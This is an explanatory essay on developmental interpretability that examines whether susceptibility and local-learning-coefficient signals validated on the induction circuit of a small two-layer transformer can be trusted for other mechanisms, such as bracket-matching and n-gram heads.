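# Whether validating induction heads licenses trust in developmental signals for other mechanisms

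## Induction heads, developmental signals and the inference between them

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Researchers save copies of the network at many points, take the same measurements on each copy, and infer from the changes which parts of the network have come to handle which patterns in the data. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) use the name for their own version of this approach, and hope that it may eventually replace the slow, part-by-part analysis of mechanistic interpretability. In that analysis, researchers propose a computation for particular parts of a trained network and test the proposal by interfering with those parts.

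The best-checked case in developmental interpretability is the induction circuit, a small group of parts that lets a language model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the same text. Researchers understood this circuit before they had the newer developmental measurements, so they could check the measurements against what they already knew. They have since applied the same measurements to other behaviours. Experiments that disable individual parts of a network provide some independent evidence about bracket matching, but no circuit is known for predicting spaces and markup. It is an open question whether success on induction is a reason to trust the measurements elsewhere.

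### Attention heads and the tests of what they do

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Given the context x, which is the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to every possible next token y, where w stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on the token y that actually comes next is ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x,w), which is small when the model gave y a high probability. Training lowers L(w), the average loss over the data.

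Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as a shared workspace for the network's components. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores earlier positions for their relevance to the current one, takes a weighted mixture of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the current position's vector. Most transformers also contain MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

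The standard way to test whether a head matters for some behaviour is ablation, which means removing or replacing the head's output and measuring the change in loss. The result depends on the replacement. Zero-ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, which is simple but can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over some dataset, and resample ablation substitutes an output recorded on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset, so an experimenter can use them to isolate a narrow language task from more general abilities such as grammar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts one average output, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements.

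*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a model's internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. It gives resample ablation as another name for the technique. If copying one head's saved activation into the other run transfers a behaviour, that head is part of the behaviour's cause. Path patching changes only what one later head receives from an earlier one.

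### How an induction head completes a repeated sequence

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that completes the pattern "A B … A" with "B". For example, in the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The vector at "sat" then carries information about "cat" as well as "sat". At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer attends to "sat" because the vector there carries information about the current token, "cat". The induction head copies information about "sat", which raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

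The mechanism needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that until the previous-token head has acted, the first "sat" and the second "cat" share no information that an attention head could use to match them. One-layer transformers therefore do not form induction heads. The induction head searches over information that the previous-token head wrote, a link called K-composition.

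Since A and B can be anything, the mechanism is a general rule rather than a table of memorised word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and must make that token more likely as the next prediction. Heads meet this definition to varying degrees, but a clear subset meets it far more than chance would allow. Several previous-token heads and induction heads may work together, and the term "induction circuit" covers all of them.

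Ablation confirms that models can depend heavily on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of zeroing every induction head in three language models that could otherwise learn synthetic token sequences from context. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell severely in the 3-billion-parameter model, but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had a small or negligible effect.

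### The 3M model and its stages

Most of the evidence on developmental signals comes from one small transformer that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). It has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs, and 3,355,016 weights. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time and has a vocabulary of only 5,000. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, legal opinions and other text. The researchers saved a copy of the model every ten steps.

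The label "1:6" means head 6 in layer 1, counting from 0. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues classified this model's heads by what each attends to and what ablating it damages. They found two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), one current-token head (0:5), which attends to the token at its own position, and two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7). They called the remaining eleven "multigram heads" because ablating them mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences, with or without gaps. They also trained three more copies of the model from different random starting points, or seeds. Each copy has the same types of head, but in different positions. In the second seed, for instance, the only induction head is 1:0.

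Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, λ, to help divide the training run into stages. It measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights near a solution. As ε goes to zero, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly like ε^λ. A lower λ means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

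The researchers estimated λ throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve levelled off or turned. They then used separate measurements, such as how strongly each head attends to the previous token, to find out what changed within each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone (bigrams) |
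| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The stages are less cleanly separated than they look in the table. The heads that later form the induction circuit begin to compose with one another in LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed other developments, either because their measurements didn't capture them or because the changes were too small to register in λ.

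### Per-token susceptibility

A stage boundary dates a change but does not connect it with a particular kind of text. For that purpose Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed an idea from physics. A magnetic susceptibility measures how much a material's magnetisation changes under a weak external field. In a language model, the counterpart of the field is a small change in the data distribution: a slightly larger share of code, for example, or at the finest grain a slightly greater weight on one token y in one context x. The counterpart of the magnetisation is the expected loss contribution of one component C, such as an attention head. For a single token, the susceptibility is

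χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Everything inside the brackets is a function of the weights w, which vary at random in a small region around their trained values w₀.

- φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is the rise in average loss when only the weights in C move and all the others stay at their trained values.
- ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) is the loss on the chosen token, measured against the loss on the average token.
- Cov is the covariance of these two quantities, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together.
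- The minus sign comes from the derivation. Extra weight on a token makes weight settings that predict it badly less probable, so if φ_C is high in those settings, its expected value falls.

The definition starts from the rate at which the expected value of φ_C changes as the data shift. Baker and colleagues prove that this rate, suitably scaled, equals the covariance in the unshifted setting, so measuring it doesn't require retraining the model on altered data.

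Computing the covariance requires a sample of weight settings near w₀. Baker and colleagues draw them from a distribution proportional to exp{−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²}. The first term in the exponent makes settings with low loss more likely, and the second keeps the weights close to the trained solution. The sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps using L estimated on random batches of data, and adds noise to each step so that the weights move around w₀. For per-token values, the researchers run four chains of 100 draws each, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300.

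The estimate uses component-only draws, in which only the weights in C move, and full-model draws, in which all the weights move. Averages that contain φ_C come from the component-only draws, but the average of the token's relative loss, ℓ_xy − L, by itself comes from the full-model draws. The estimate is therefore the negative of the covariance within the component-only draws, plus a correction. The correction is the average of φ_C times the amount by which the token's average relative loss in the full-model draws exceeds its average in the component-only draws.

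Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling, because successive draws are correlated and the effect of settings such as γ is poorly understood. The problem can be severe in larger models. Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters, SGLD with standard settings moves each weight by several times its own magnitude and changes the model's predictions.

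### Reading the sign

An example with four invented draws shows how the sign arises. Suppose the trained model has an average loss of 3.0 and only head C's weights change. For simplicity, suppose also that the same draws are used for every average.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss L | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | |
| φ_C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Loss on a repeated word | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.0375 |
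| Loss on a rival word | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.0250 |
| Loss on an unaffected word | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.0125 |

For the repeated word, subtracting L from the token's loss gives −2.1, −1.8, −1.5 and −1.2, with a mean of −1.65. The deviations from that mean are −0.45, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.45. The corresponding deviations of φ_C from its mean of 0.25 are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Multiplying each pair of deviations and averaging the four products gives a covariance of 0.0375. χ is the negative of this covariance, so χ = −0.0375.

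The negative value means that disturbances of head C which harm the model overall harm its prediction of this word even more. We would expect this if the head helps to predict the word, so Baker and colleagues read a negative susceptibility as the component "expressing" the token. The rival word becomes more probable the more the head is disturbed. A positive value therefore suggests that the intact head works against the token, either by promoting an alternative or by simply lowering the token's probability. Baker and colleagues call this "suppressing".

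These labels need some caution because the sign of a susceptibility is relative to the average token. The unaffected word's loss never changes, yet its susceptibility is positive because the average token's loss rose. Before analysing their data, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's mean over all the sampled tokens. This cancels the part of the formula common to every token, but the comparison is still relative. A positive value can mean active suppression, or it can mean that the head has less to do with this token than with most.

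### From single values to groups of tokens

Each token in context has one susceptibility per attention head, so in the 3M model it has a list of 16 numbers. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plot these lists as points and track them over training. Tokens that the heads respond to similarly lie close together, and a set of such neighbours forms a token group.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, offer a theoretical reason to expect meaningful groups. They decompose the data distribution into modes, which are patterns that link certain contexts to certain continuations, and show that

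χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄,

where χ_αβ is the model's response to a pair of modes, s_αβ(xy) is the extent to which that pair accounts for y following x, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. The s terms depend only on the data and the χ_αβ terms only on the pair of modes and the model. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their s terms are similar and so are their susceptibilities. The reverse does not always hold. Two tokens may also land together because the model has no response to the mode that would tell them apart.

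To describe the groups, researchers sort tokens into categories. Baker and colleagues began with six, and Wang, Baker and colleagues use eight:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Word start | A space followed by letters |
| Word end | Letters, with a space, delimiter or formatting token coming next |
| Word part | Letters that do not end a word |
| Induction | The last token of a repeated pair, under the rule below |
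| Spacing | One or more spaces, newlines, tabs or similar characters |
| Delimiter | Brackets, including combinations such as a bracket and a comma |
| Formatting | Other structural marks, such as full stops and slashes |
| Numeric | One or more digits |

Some categories overlap. Most depend on the token alone, but word ends, word parts and induction tokens depend on the surrounding text as well.

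An induction pattern is a sequence x y U x y, in which x and y are single tokens and U is any stretch of text, which may be empty or contain x or y. The final y is the induction token. To exclude pairs that a model could predict from bigram statistics, y must follow x no more than 5 per cent of the time in general, as estimated from samples of the Pile. Neither x nor y may be one of twelve very common tokens: the space, the newline, the comma, the full stop, the colon, and the words "the", "to", "and", "by", "in", "a" and "be".

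### The inference

Wang, Baker and colleagues explicitly reason from induction to other behaviours. After recognising the induction circuit in their plots, they treat other large changes as candidates for new computational structure, most prominently one involving spacing tokens. In their conclusion they write that "the visual emergence of known structures like the induction circuit validates our approach". Gordon and colleagues apply the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and find hundreds of token groups. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the approach, using susceptibilities to choose changes in the training data that speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit.

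The strength of the claim varies. At its most modest, a token group is a lead for later mechanistic study. The abstract of *Embryology of a Language Model* goes further and presents the method as a way to uncover novel mechanisms. In that bolder form the inference runs as follows:

1. On induction, the developmental signal agrees with independent evidence. Susceptibilities single out the heads that earlier work had already assigned to the induction circuit.
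2. The same computation applies to other tokens. Nothing in the formula refers to induction, and researchers use it on spacing, delimiter and formatting tokens too.
3. Therefore the groupings that the signal produces among those other tokens also reflect real mechanisms inside the model.

A "real mechanism" here is a set of components that the model uses to predict the tokens in question, so ablating or patching those components would change these predictions specifically. It may be localized in a few identifiable heads, as induction is in the 3M model, or diffuse, with many heads each contributing a little.

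## What was validated on the induction circuit

Researchers have tested whether susceptibilities in the 3M model agree with independent evidence about which heads perform induction, when the circuit forms during training, and which training data makes it form. The results were mostly positive. They also compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation on individual tokens and found almost no agreement.

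### Which heads are the right ones

A fair test needs a list of the correct heads that does not depend on susceptibilities. Hoogland and colleagues compiled most of that list by measuring attention, which identified the previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and the induction heads (1:6 and 1:7).

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues checked these labels by mean ablation. For each head, they searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most when they ablated that head. They counted such a token as part of an induction pattern if it completed a repeated sequence and the head attended most strongly to the position that its supposed role required. When the sequence is "A B … A", that position is the first B for an induction head and the second A for a previous-token head.

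The case for listing the current-token head, 0:5, is weaker. The standard account of the circuit needs only previous-token heads and induction heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand what 0:5 does, and the link they single out is with the layer 1 multigram heads, not the induction heads. Baker and colleagues nevertheless treat 0:5 as part of the circuit, and Wang, Baker and colleagues say they define the circuit to include it. If susceptibilities group 0:5 with the other four heads, the match is partly due to how the circuit was defined.

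### Principal components of the susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 tokens at random from each of their datasets, which range from legal opinions to computer code. They estimated each head's susceptibility to each token at the end of training and arranged the results in two matrices, one for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each of the layer's eight heads. They standardised the columns to put all the heads on the same scale.

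They then applied principal component analysis, which breaks a matrix into patterns called components. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as any single pattern can, and the second for as much as possible of what remains. Each component has a loading for every head and a coefficient for every token. Multiplying a head's loading by a token's coefficient gives the component's contribution to that head's susceptibility to that token.

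A component can account for very little variation and still separate the heads. For example, suppose a layer has two heads and the sample contains four tokens.

| Token | Circuit head | Other head | Average of the two | Circuit head minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| Induction token | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Word start | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Space | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

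Here the first component is the response that the two heads share, and it accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variance. The second is the difference between their responses, which accounts for only 0.2 per cent but holds all the information about which head is which.

The real matrices look much the same. Baker and colleagues described each component by counting how many of the tokens with the largest coefficients fell into each token category.

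| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All alike | Word endings, induction tokens and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Word endings against induction tokens |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly the bracket-matching heads | Closing brackets, among others |

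The first component shows how similar the heads' responses are. If every pair of layer 1 heads were equally correlated, a 99.14 per cent share of the variance would imply a correlation of about 0.99. Baker and colleagues connect this component with word segmentation, the problem of finding where words begin and end in a stream of tokens.

The second component has positive loadings on 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and on 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative loadings on all the other heads. This division exactly matches the list of circuit heads. Because the first component is nearly uniform, the second must have loadings of both signs, so the evidence is in which heads have which sign.

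Induction tokens have negative coefficients on this component, so it lowers susceptibility to those tokens in the circuit heads, which have positive loadings, and raises it in the other heads. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. The roles are reversed for word endings.

"Expresses" is a relative term here. *Patterning* notes that the heads' average susceptibilities to induction tokens are all positive before standardisation, so the heads differ in the size of their response, not its sign. In the invented example, the circuit head's value for the induction token is also positive, and it counts as expression only because the other head's value is higher. The distributions that Baker and colleagues plot for patent texts fit this. On induction tokens, the values for both the layer 1 multigram heads and the induction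 head 1:6 shift upwards, towards suppression, but those for 1:6 shift less.

A component that explains so little of the variance could be a sampling artifact, so Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent draws of tokens. They found that the loadings varied too little to undermine their interpretation. This check does not cover the random sampling of weights from which they estimated the susceptibilities.

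The clean split by sign also depends on analysing each layer separately. Wang, Baker and colleagues put all 16 heads into one matrix, in which the second component accounts for 2.62 per cent of the variance. Its loadings are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1, so sign mostly separates the layers. The circuit still stands out within each layer, because the previous-token and current-token heads have the largest loadings in layer 0 and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in layer 1.

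### The same result in four seeds

Baker and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer analysis on the three other copies of the model, in which the circuit occupies different positions.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues report that, in all four seeds, the heads with positive loadings on the second component are those of the induction circuit. This is the strongest part of the evidence about heads. If the match in seed 1 came from some quirk of particular head positions, it would not follow the circuit to 1:0, and then to 1:1 and 1:3, after appearing at 1:6 and 1:7. The four models had different random starting weights and orderings of the training data but the same architecture, tokenizer and training set,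 so the replication does not test whether the result holds when those change.

### A check on whole trajectories

The per-token analysis uses only the end of training. As a check, Baker and colleagues built another matrix from 29 checkpoints between step 0 and step 49,900. Each row is one dataset at one checkpoint, and each column is one of the 16 heads. Each entry is that head's susceptibility to a shift towards the whole dataset, such as a larger share of code, rather than towards a single token.

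Three components account for 98 per cent of the variance in this matrix:

- The first (85.78 per cent) loads on every head.
- The second (10.76 per cent) loads strongly and positively on 0:1 and negatively on the six multigram heads of layer 1.
- The third (1.63 per cent) loads positively on 0:0 and 0:5, and negatively on 0:2, 0:7, 1:6 and 1:7.

Baker and colleagues emphasise that the second component again separates the multigram heads of layer 1 from the induction heads, but the five circuit heads do not appear together on any component. Head 0:1 stands out on the second, while 0:5 and the two induction heads have opposite signs on the third. Head 0:4 is not among the strong loadings they list for either the second or the third. The trajectories therefore support the distinction between two kinds of layer 1 head, but nobody would have identified the circuit as a unit from them. Even the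 partial agreement is not fully independent, because a head's susceptibility to a dataset is an average of its per-token susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and say that broad agreement is unsurprising.

### When the circuit forms

Researchers had dated the circuit's formation with other measurements before they had susceptibilities. One, the prefix-matching score, is high if a head shows the attention pattern that defines an induction head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues informally describe K-composition, a score for a pair of heads in different layers, as how much the later head reads from the part of the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. This score depends only on the weights, so it can rise before the pair visibly affects attention or predictions.

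A third measurement, the in-context learning score, is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. It becomes more negative as the model makes better use of earlier text.

Wang, Baker and colleagues set their own results for seed 1 against these measurements.

| Measurement | When it changes |
|---|---|
| K-composition of previous-token and induction heads | Rises gradually from about step 2,000, with a sudden change of slope near step 8,500 |
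| Prefix-matching and in-context learning scores | Mostly in stage LM4, steps 8,500–17,000 |
| Average susceptibility to induction tokens | Rises slowly from about step 2,000, then rapidly from some point before step 10,000 |
| Second component's share of the variance among induction tokens | 2.3% at step 9,000; 6.4% at step 17,500 |

The average susceptibility follows K-composition quite closely, rising slowly from around step 2,000 and faster several thousand steps later. The second component's share nearly triples at roughly the time the attention scores change most. Wang, Baker and colleagues first saw this change as a thickening in a two-dimensional plot of the tokens. They calculated the share from the original susceptibilities, so the plotting method cannot have produced the change.

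The comparison is coarse, though, because the two percentages come from checkpoints 8,500 steps apart. The researchers chose these checkpoints because earlier work had placed stage boundaries near them. A sharp jump at step 10,000 and a steady climb over the whole interval would give the same two figures. The result shows that the component grows during the right stage, but not whether it grows before or after the change in attention.

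The local learning coefficient has passed a finer test of timing, at the level of individual heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient for one head at a time, keeping all other weights fixed and using code from GitHub in place of the usual mixture of text. The curve for head 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6, which suggested that these two induction heads form at different times. To check, they mean-ablated each induction head in turn and measured the in-context learning score that remained. The score attributable to 1:7 also improved several thousand steps before that of 1:6.

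Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used the same estimates to predict that head 1:6 was more specialised than the other head in the kinds of repetition common in code. At the end of training, the two heads had almost identical coefficients on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a markedly higher one on code. The researchers then looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most when each head was ablated, and found more punctuation and special characters among those for 1:6. This support is informal because they judged it by reading examples, but the developmental signal came first, and ablation could have contradicted it.

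### Where the measures disagree

Baker and colleagues zero-ablated heads 0:0 and 1:2 separately and compared the change in each token's loss with its susceptibility for that head, on code and on mathematics problems. The correlation was negligible for both heads on both kinds of text.

Neither 0:0 nor 1:2 belongs to the induction circuit, so this comparison does not show whether the two measures agree for the heads that susceptibilities identified correctly. Baker and colleagues also give an example from 1:4, another multigram head. In a passage of legal text, repeated sequences stand out clearly in the head's positive susceptibilities, but no such pattern is visible in the effects of ablating the head or in the model's ordinary losses.

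A second comparison covered all 16 heads. A language model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can calculate from the weights how much each unit of a head's output adds directly to each token's logit. If a negative susceptibility means that a head promotes a token, this direct effect should tend to be positive for tokens with negative susceptibilities.

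Baker and colleagues averaged both quantities for each token, found no clear relation, and rejected the hypothesis. The slopes and the proportion of variation explained were both very small, and the direction of the slope differed between heads.

This test is not well suited to induction heads. An induction head can raise the score of almost any token, depending on what it copies from the earlier text. Averaging over all contexts discards the information that determines which token it raises. The negative result rules out a simple reading of susceptibility as a fixed preference for certain tokens, but it provides little information about how a head behaves in a given context.

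### How heads can match when token effects do not

Zero-ablation removes a head's whole output at once, whereas susceptibility comes from many small random changes to the head's weights, most of which leave the model working well. Susceptibility is also relative to the average token. A token could therefore depend heavily on a head's output and still respond to small changes in the head's weights much as other tokens do.

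The principal components suggest a further reason. In layer 1, over 99 per cent of the variation in susceptibility is shared by all the heads, and the contrast that identifies the circuit accounts for 0.39 per cent. If the effects of ablating a head followed that contrast perfectly, their correlation with the head's raw susceptibilities would be the square root of the contrast's share of the variance, which is √0.0039, or about 0.06, for a head with the average share. In layer 0 it would be √0.0183, or about 0.14. A plot of individual tokens would therefore appear to show no relationship, even though the information that separates the heads agreed completely with ablation.

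This calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that ablation effects follow the second component. Researchers could test that by removing the first component from the susceptibilities and comparing what is left with ablation effects in 0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7.

Baker and colleagues interpret the low correlation as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation and loss do not. But random noise would also be uncorrelated with ablation. Their better evidence against noise comes from a consistency check. They estimated each head's susceptibility to a mixture in which a new dataset made up 10 per cent, and separately averaged the head's per-token susceptibilities over that dataset. In theory, the average should be ten times the susceptibility to the mixture. Across heads and datasets, the two had a correlation of 0.958, and the fitted slope was 9.794.

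The values also vary with context in ways that make sense. In scientific papers, head 0:0's susceptibilities to the token "to" are positive when it is an English word and negative when it is inside a typesetting command. The estimates therefore contain real information about how the model responds to data. However, the comparison with ablation does not support treating one head's value for one token as a measure of that head's part in predicting the token.

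### Re-weighting the training data

The evidence up to this point is correlational. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet used susceptibilities to decide how to change the training data, then trained new models to see whether the induction circuit responded.

Their method starts from the definition of susceptibility. Let μ_i be the expected loss contribution of head i, and let h_k be the extra weight given to token k in the training data. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility χ_ik is the rate at which μ_i changes as h_k increases. When the changes are small, the effects of different tokens simply add up:

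dμ_i = Σ_k χ_ik dh_k.

Written for all the heads at once, this is dμ = χ dh. It predicts how the heads will respond to a given change in the data. Wang and Murfet want the reverse, which is to choose a response and find the change in the data that produces it. The matrix χ has no ordinary inverse, because it has only 16 rows, one for each head, and a column for every token. Many different re-weightings would produce the same response. The pseudoinverse, written χ†, selects the smallest of them:

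dh = χ†dμ.

For a single principal component, let u be its pattern across heads and v its pattern across tokens, each scaled to length 1, and let σ be the strength of the link between them. Re-weighting the data by v changes the heads by σu, so re-weighting it by v/σ changes them by u. If the target is the second component, each token's weight should change in proportion to its coefficient on that component. Induction tokens lie at the negative end, so Wang and Murfet predicted that giving them more weight would speed up the circuit's formation and that giving them less would delay or prevent it.

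In a biomedical abstract used as an illustration, the most strongly negative tokens belong to rare technical terms, and only from each term's second appearance onwards. We would expect this pattern in text that an induction circuit helps to predict.

### Design and results

Wang and Murfet calculated susceptibilities in the original model for about 4,000 steps' worth of training text. They then trained new models from scratch on repeated passes through this text for around 20,000 steps, well past the point at which the circuit normally forms. They kept the text the same but changed how much each token's loss counted in training.

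The researchers gave tokens with coefficients below −2 a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition, and tokens with coefficients above 0 a weight of 1 in every condition. They interpolated linearly in between, so a token with a coefficient of −1 had a weight of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.5. They trained four models in each condition, 16 in all, and tracked the circuit with the prefix-matching score and the corresponding score for previous-token heads.

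| Condition | Weight on the most negative tokens | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance, first seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repress-0x | 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| Baseline-1x | 1 | Typically one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| Induce-2x | 2 | Form earlier than in the baseline | 2.88% |
| Induce-4x | 4 | Form earlier than in the baseline; often three | 2.16% |

The prediction held in both directions. Extra weight made the induction heads form sooner and gave them higher prefix-matching scores, and the previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. With a weight of zero, the heads' susceptibilities to induction tokens were about ten times smaller than in the baseline. *Patterning* says in its conclusion that suppression prevented the circuit "entirely", but the wording in its results section, "almost entirely", is more accurate. Training ended at around 20,000 steps,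 so a very long delay would also look like prevention.

In the last column of the table, the second component's share falls sharply when the circuit is missing, as expected. But it does not grow when the circuit is stronger, and the share reported for the models that often had three induction heads is below the baseline's. These figures come from one seed per condition, so small differences may mean little. They suggest that the share can indicate whether the circuit is present but is a poor measure of its strength.

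### What the intervention tested

The baseline models are a useful control because they went through the same repeated passes over the same limited text, so repetition alone cannot explain the differences between conditions. Wang and Murfet do not report conditions in which they gave the extra or reduced weight either to randomly chosen tokens or to tokens chosen with a simple rule for finding repeated pairs.

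The second of these controls matters more. If predicting repeated sequences no longer lowers the training loss, little drives the formation of a circuit that predicts them, so anyone who knew what induction heads do could have made the same forecast without measuring susceptibilities. The experiment does confirm that the tokens at the negative end of the component drive the circuit's formation, but not that susceptibilities find these tokens better than a text search would. Susceptibilities also take far more computation than a text search. Calculating enough of them for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

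The experiment is also a loose test of the equation. The equation describes very small changes around a trained model, whereas Wang and Murfet made large changes from the start of training. Re-weighting in proportion to v would also have moved the weights of word endings in the opposite direction to those of induction tokens, but they left all tokens with positive coefficients unchanged. They confirmed the direction of the effect but did not test the equation's numerical predictions.

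The intervention also affected more than induction. In the models with a weight of zero, susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed somewhat. These models also had the highest loss on the original data, as expected given how common repeated sequences are. In most conditions, the loss curves began to separate around when the circuit would normally form, which is consistent with the circuit accounting for much of the difference.

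### The extent of the validation

The second component of the per-token susceptibilities, calculated separately for each layer at the end of training, separates the previous-token and induction heads from the multigram heads. This result was validated in four seeds of one small architecture. The component also groups the current-token head with the induction circuit, but the independent evidence for that grouping is weaker.

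The timing result comes from seed 1. The component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises somewhere between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when attention scores show the induction heads forming.

In the intervention experiments, removing the training loss on tokens at the component's negative end prevented almost all induction heads from forming within about 20,000 steps, and multiplying that loss by two or four made them form sooner. The token-by-token comparison with ablation did not include any heads in the circuit.

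## Bracket-matching and n-gram heads in the same model

The other heads in the 3M model provide the closest test of whether the induction result transfers, because the architecture, training data and measurements stay the same and only the mechanism changes. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ablated every head in this model, so there is separate evidence of what the heads outside the induction circuit do. Most of them help to predict common token sequences, and three help to close brackets.

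### Restricting the coefficient to one head or one kind of text

The local learning coefficient λ depends on which weights may vary and on which data determine the loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues restrict the weights, the data, or both, and call the results refined local learning coefficients.

Let v be the weights in one component V, such as an attention head, and let u be all the other weights. Fix u at its trained values and let v vary near its own. Choose a data distribution q′, which may be the full training mixture or something narrower, such as code. Now let vol(ε) be the volume of settings of v whose average loss on q′ lies within ε of the trained model's. The refined coefficient is

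λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)], as ε → 0.

For small ε, each halving of ε, the permitted rise in loss, shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, which is about a million if λ is 20 and a billion if λ is 30. This means λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the head's weights after each halving. A head that has memorised many separate sequences should take more bits to specify than one with a simple job.

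The researchers estimate the coefficient by averaging the rise in loss on q′ over SGLD draws of v and multiplying by nβ. When q′ is the training distribution, this estimate is nβ times the expected value of φ_C, the quantity in the susceptibility formula. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined coefficient as the data shift. Because the two signals are so closely related, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and ablation.

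The estimates also rely on a theory that assumes the weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues cannot guarantee that the values are accurate for transformers, but they think the ordering of the heads is probably correct.

### The n-gram heads of layer 1

An n-gram is a common run of n tokens, and a skip n-gram is a common sequence with a gap in it, such as "prevent … from". Wang, Hoogland and colleagues call both "multigrams". They expected heads that specialise in multigrams to have lower coefficients on code than on the full mixture, because many of the sequences these heads have learned are rare in code. They expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code, because code often repeats variable names and syntax. Both predictions held in layer 1, where heads 1:0 to 1:5 had lower coefficients on code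 and the two induction heads had higher ones.

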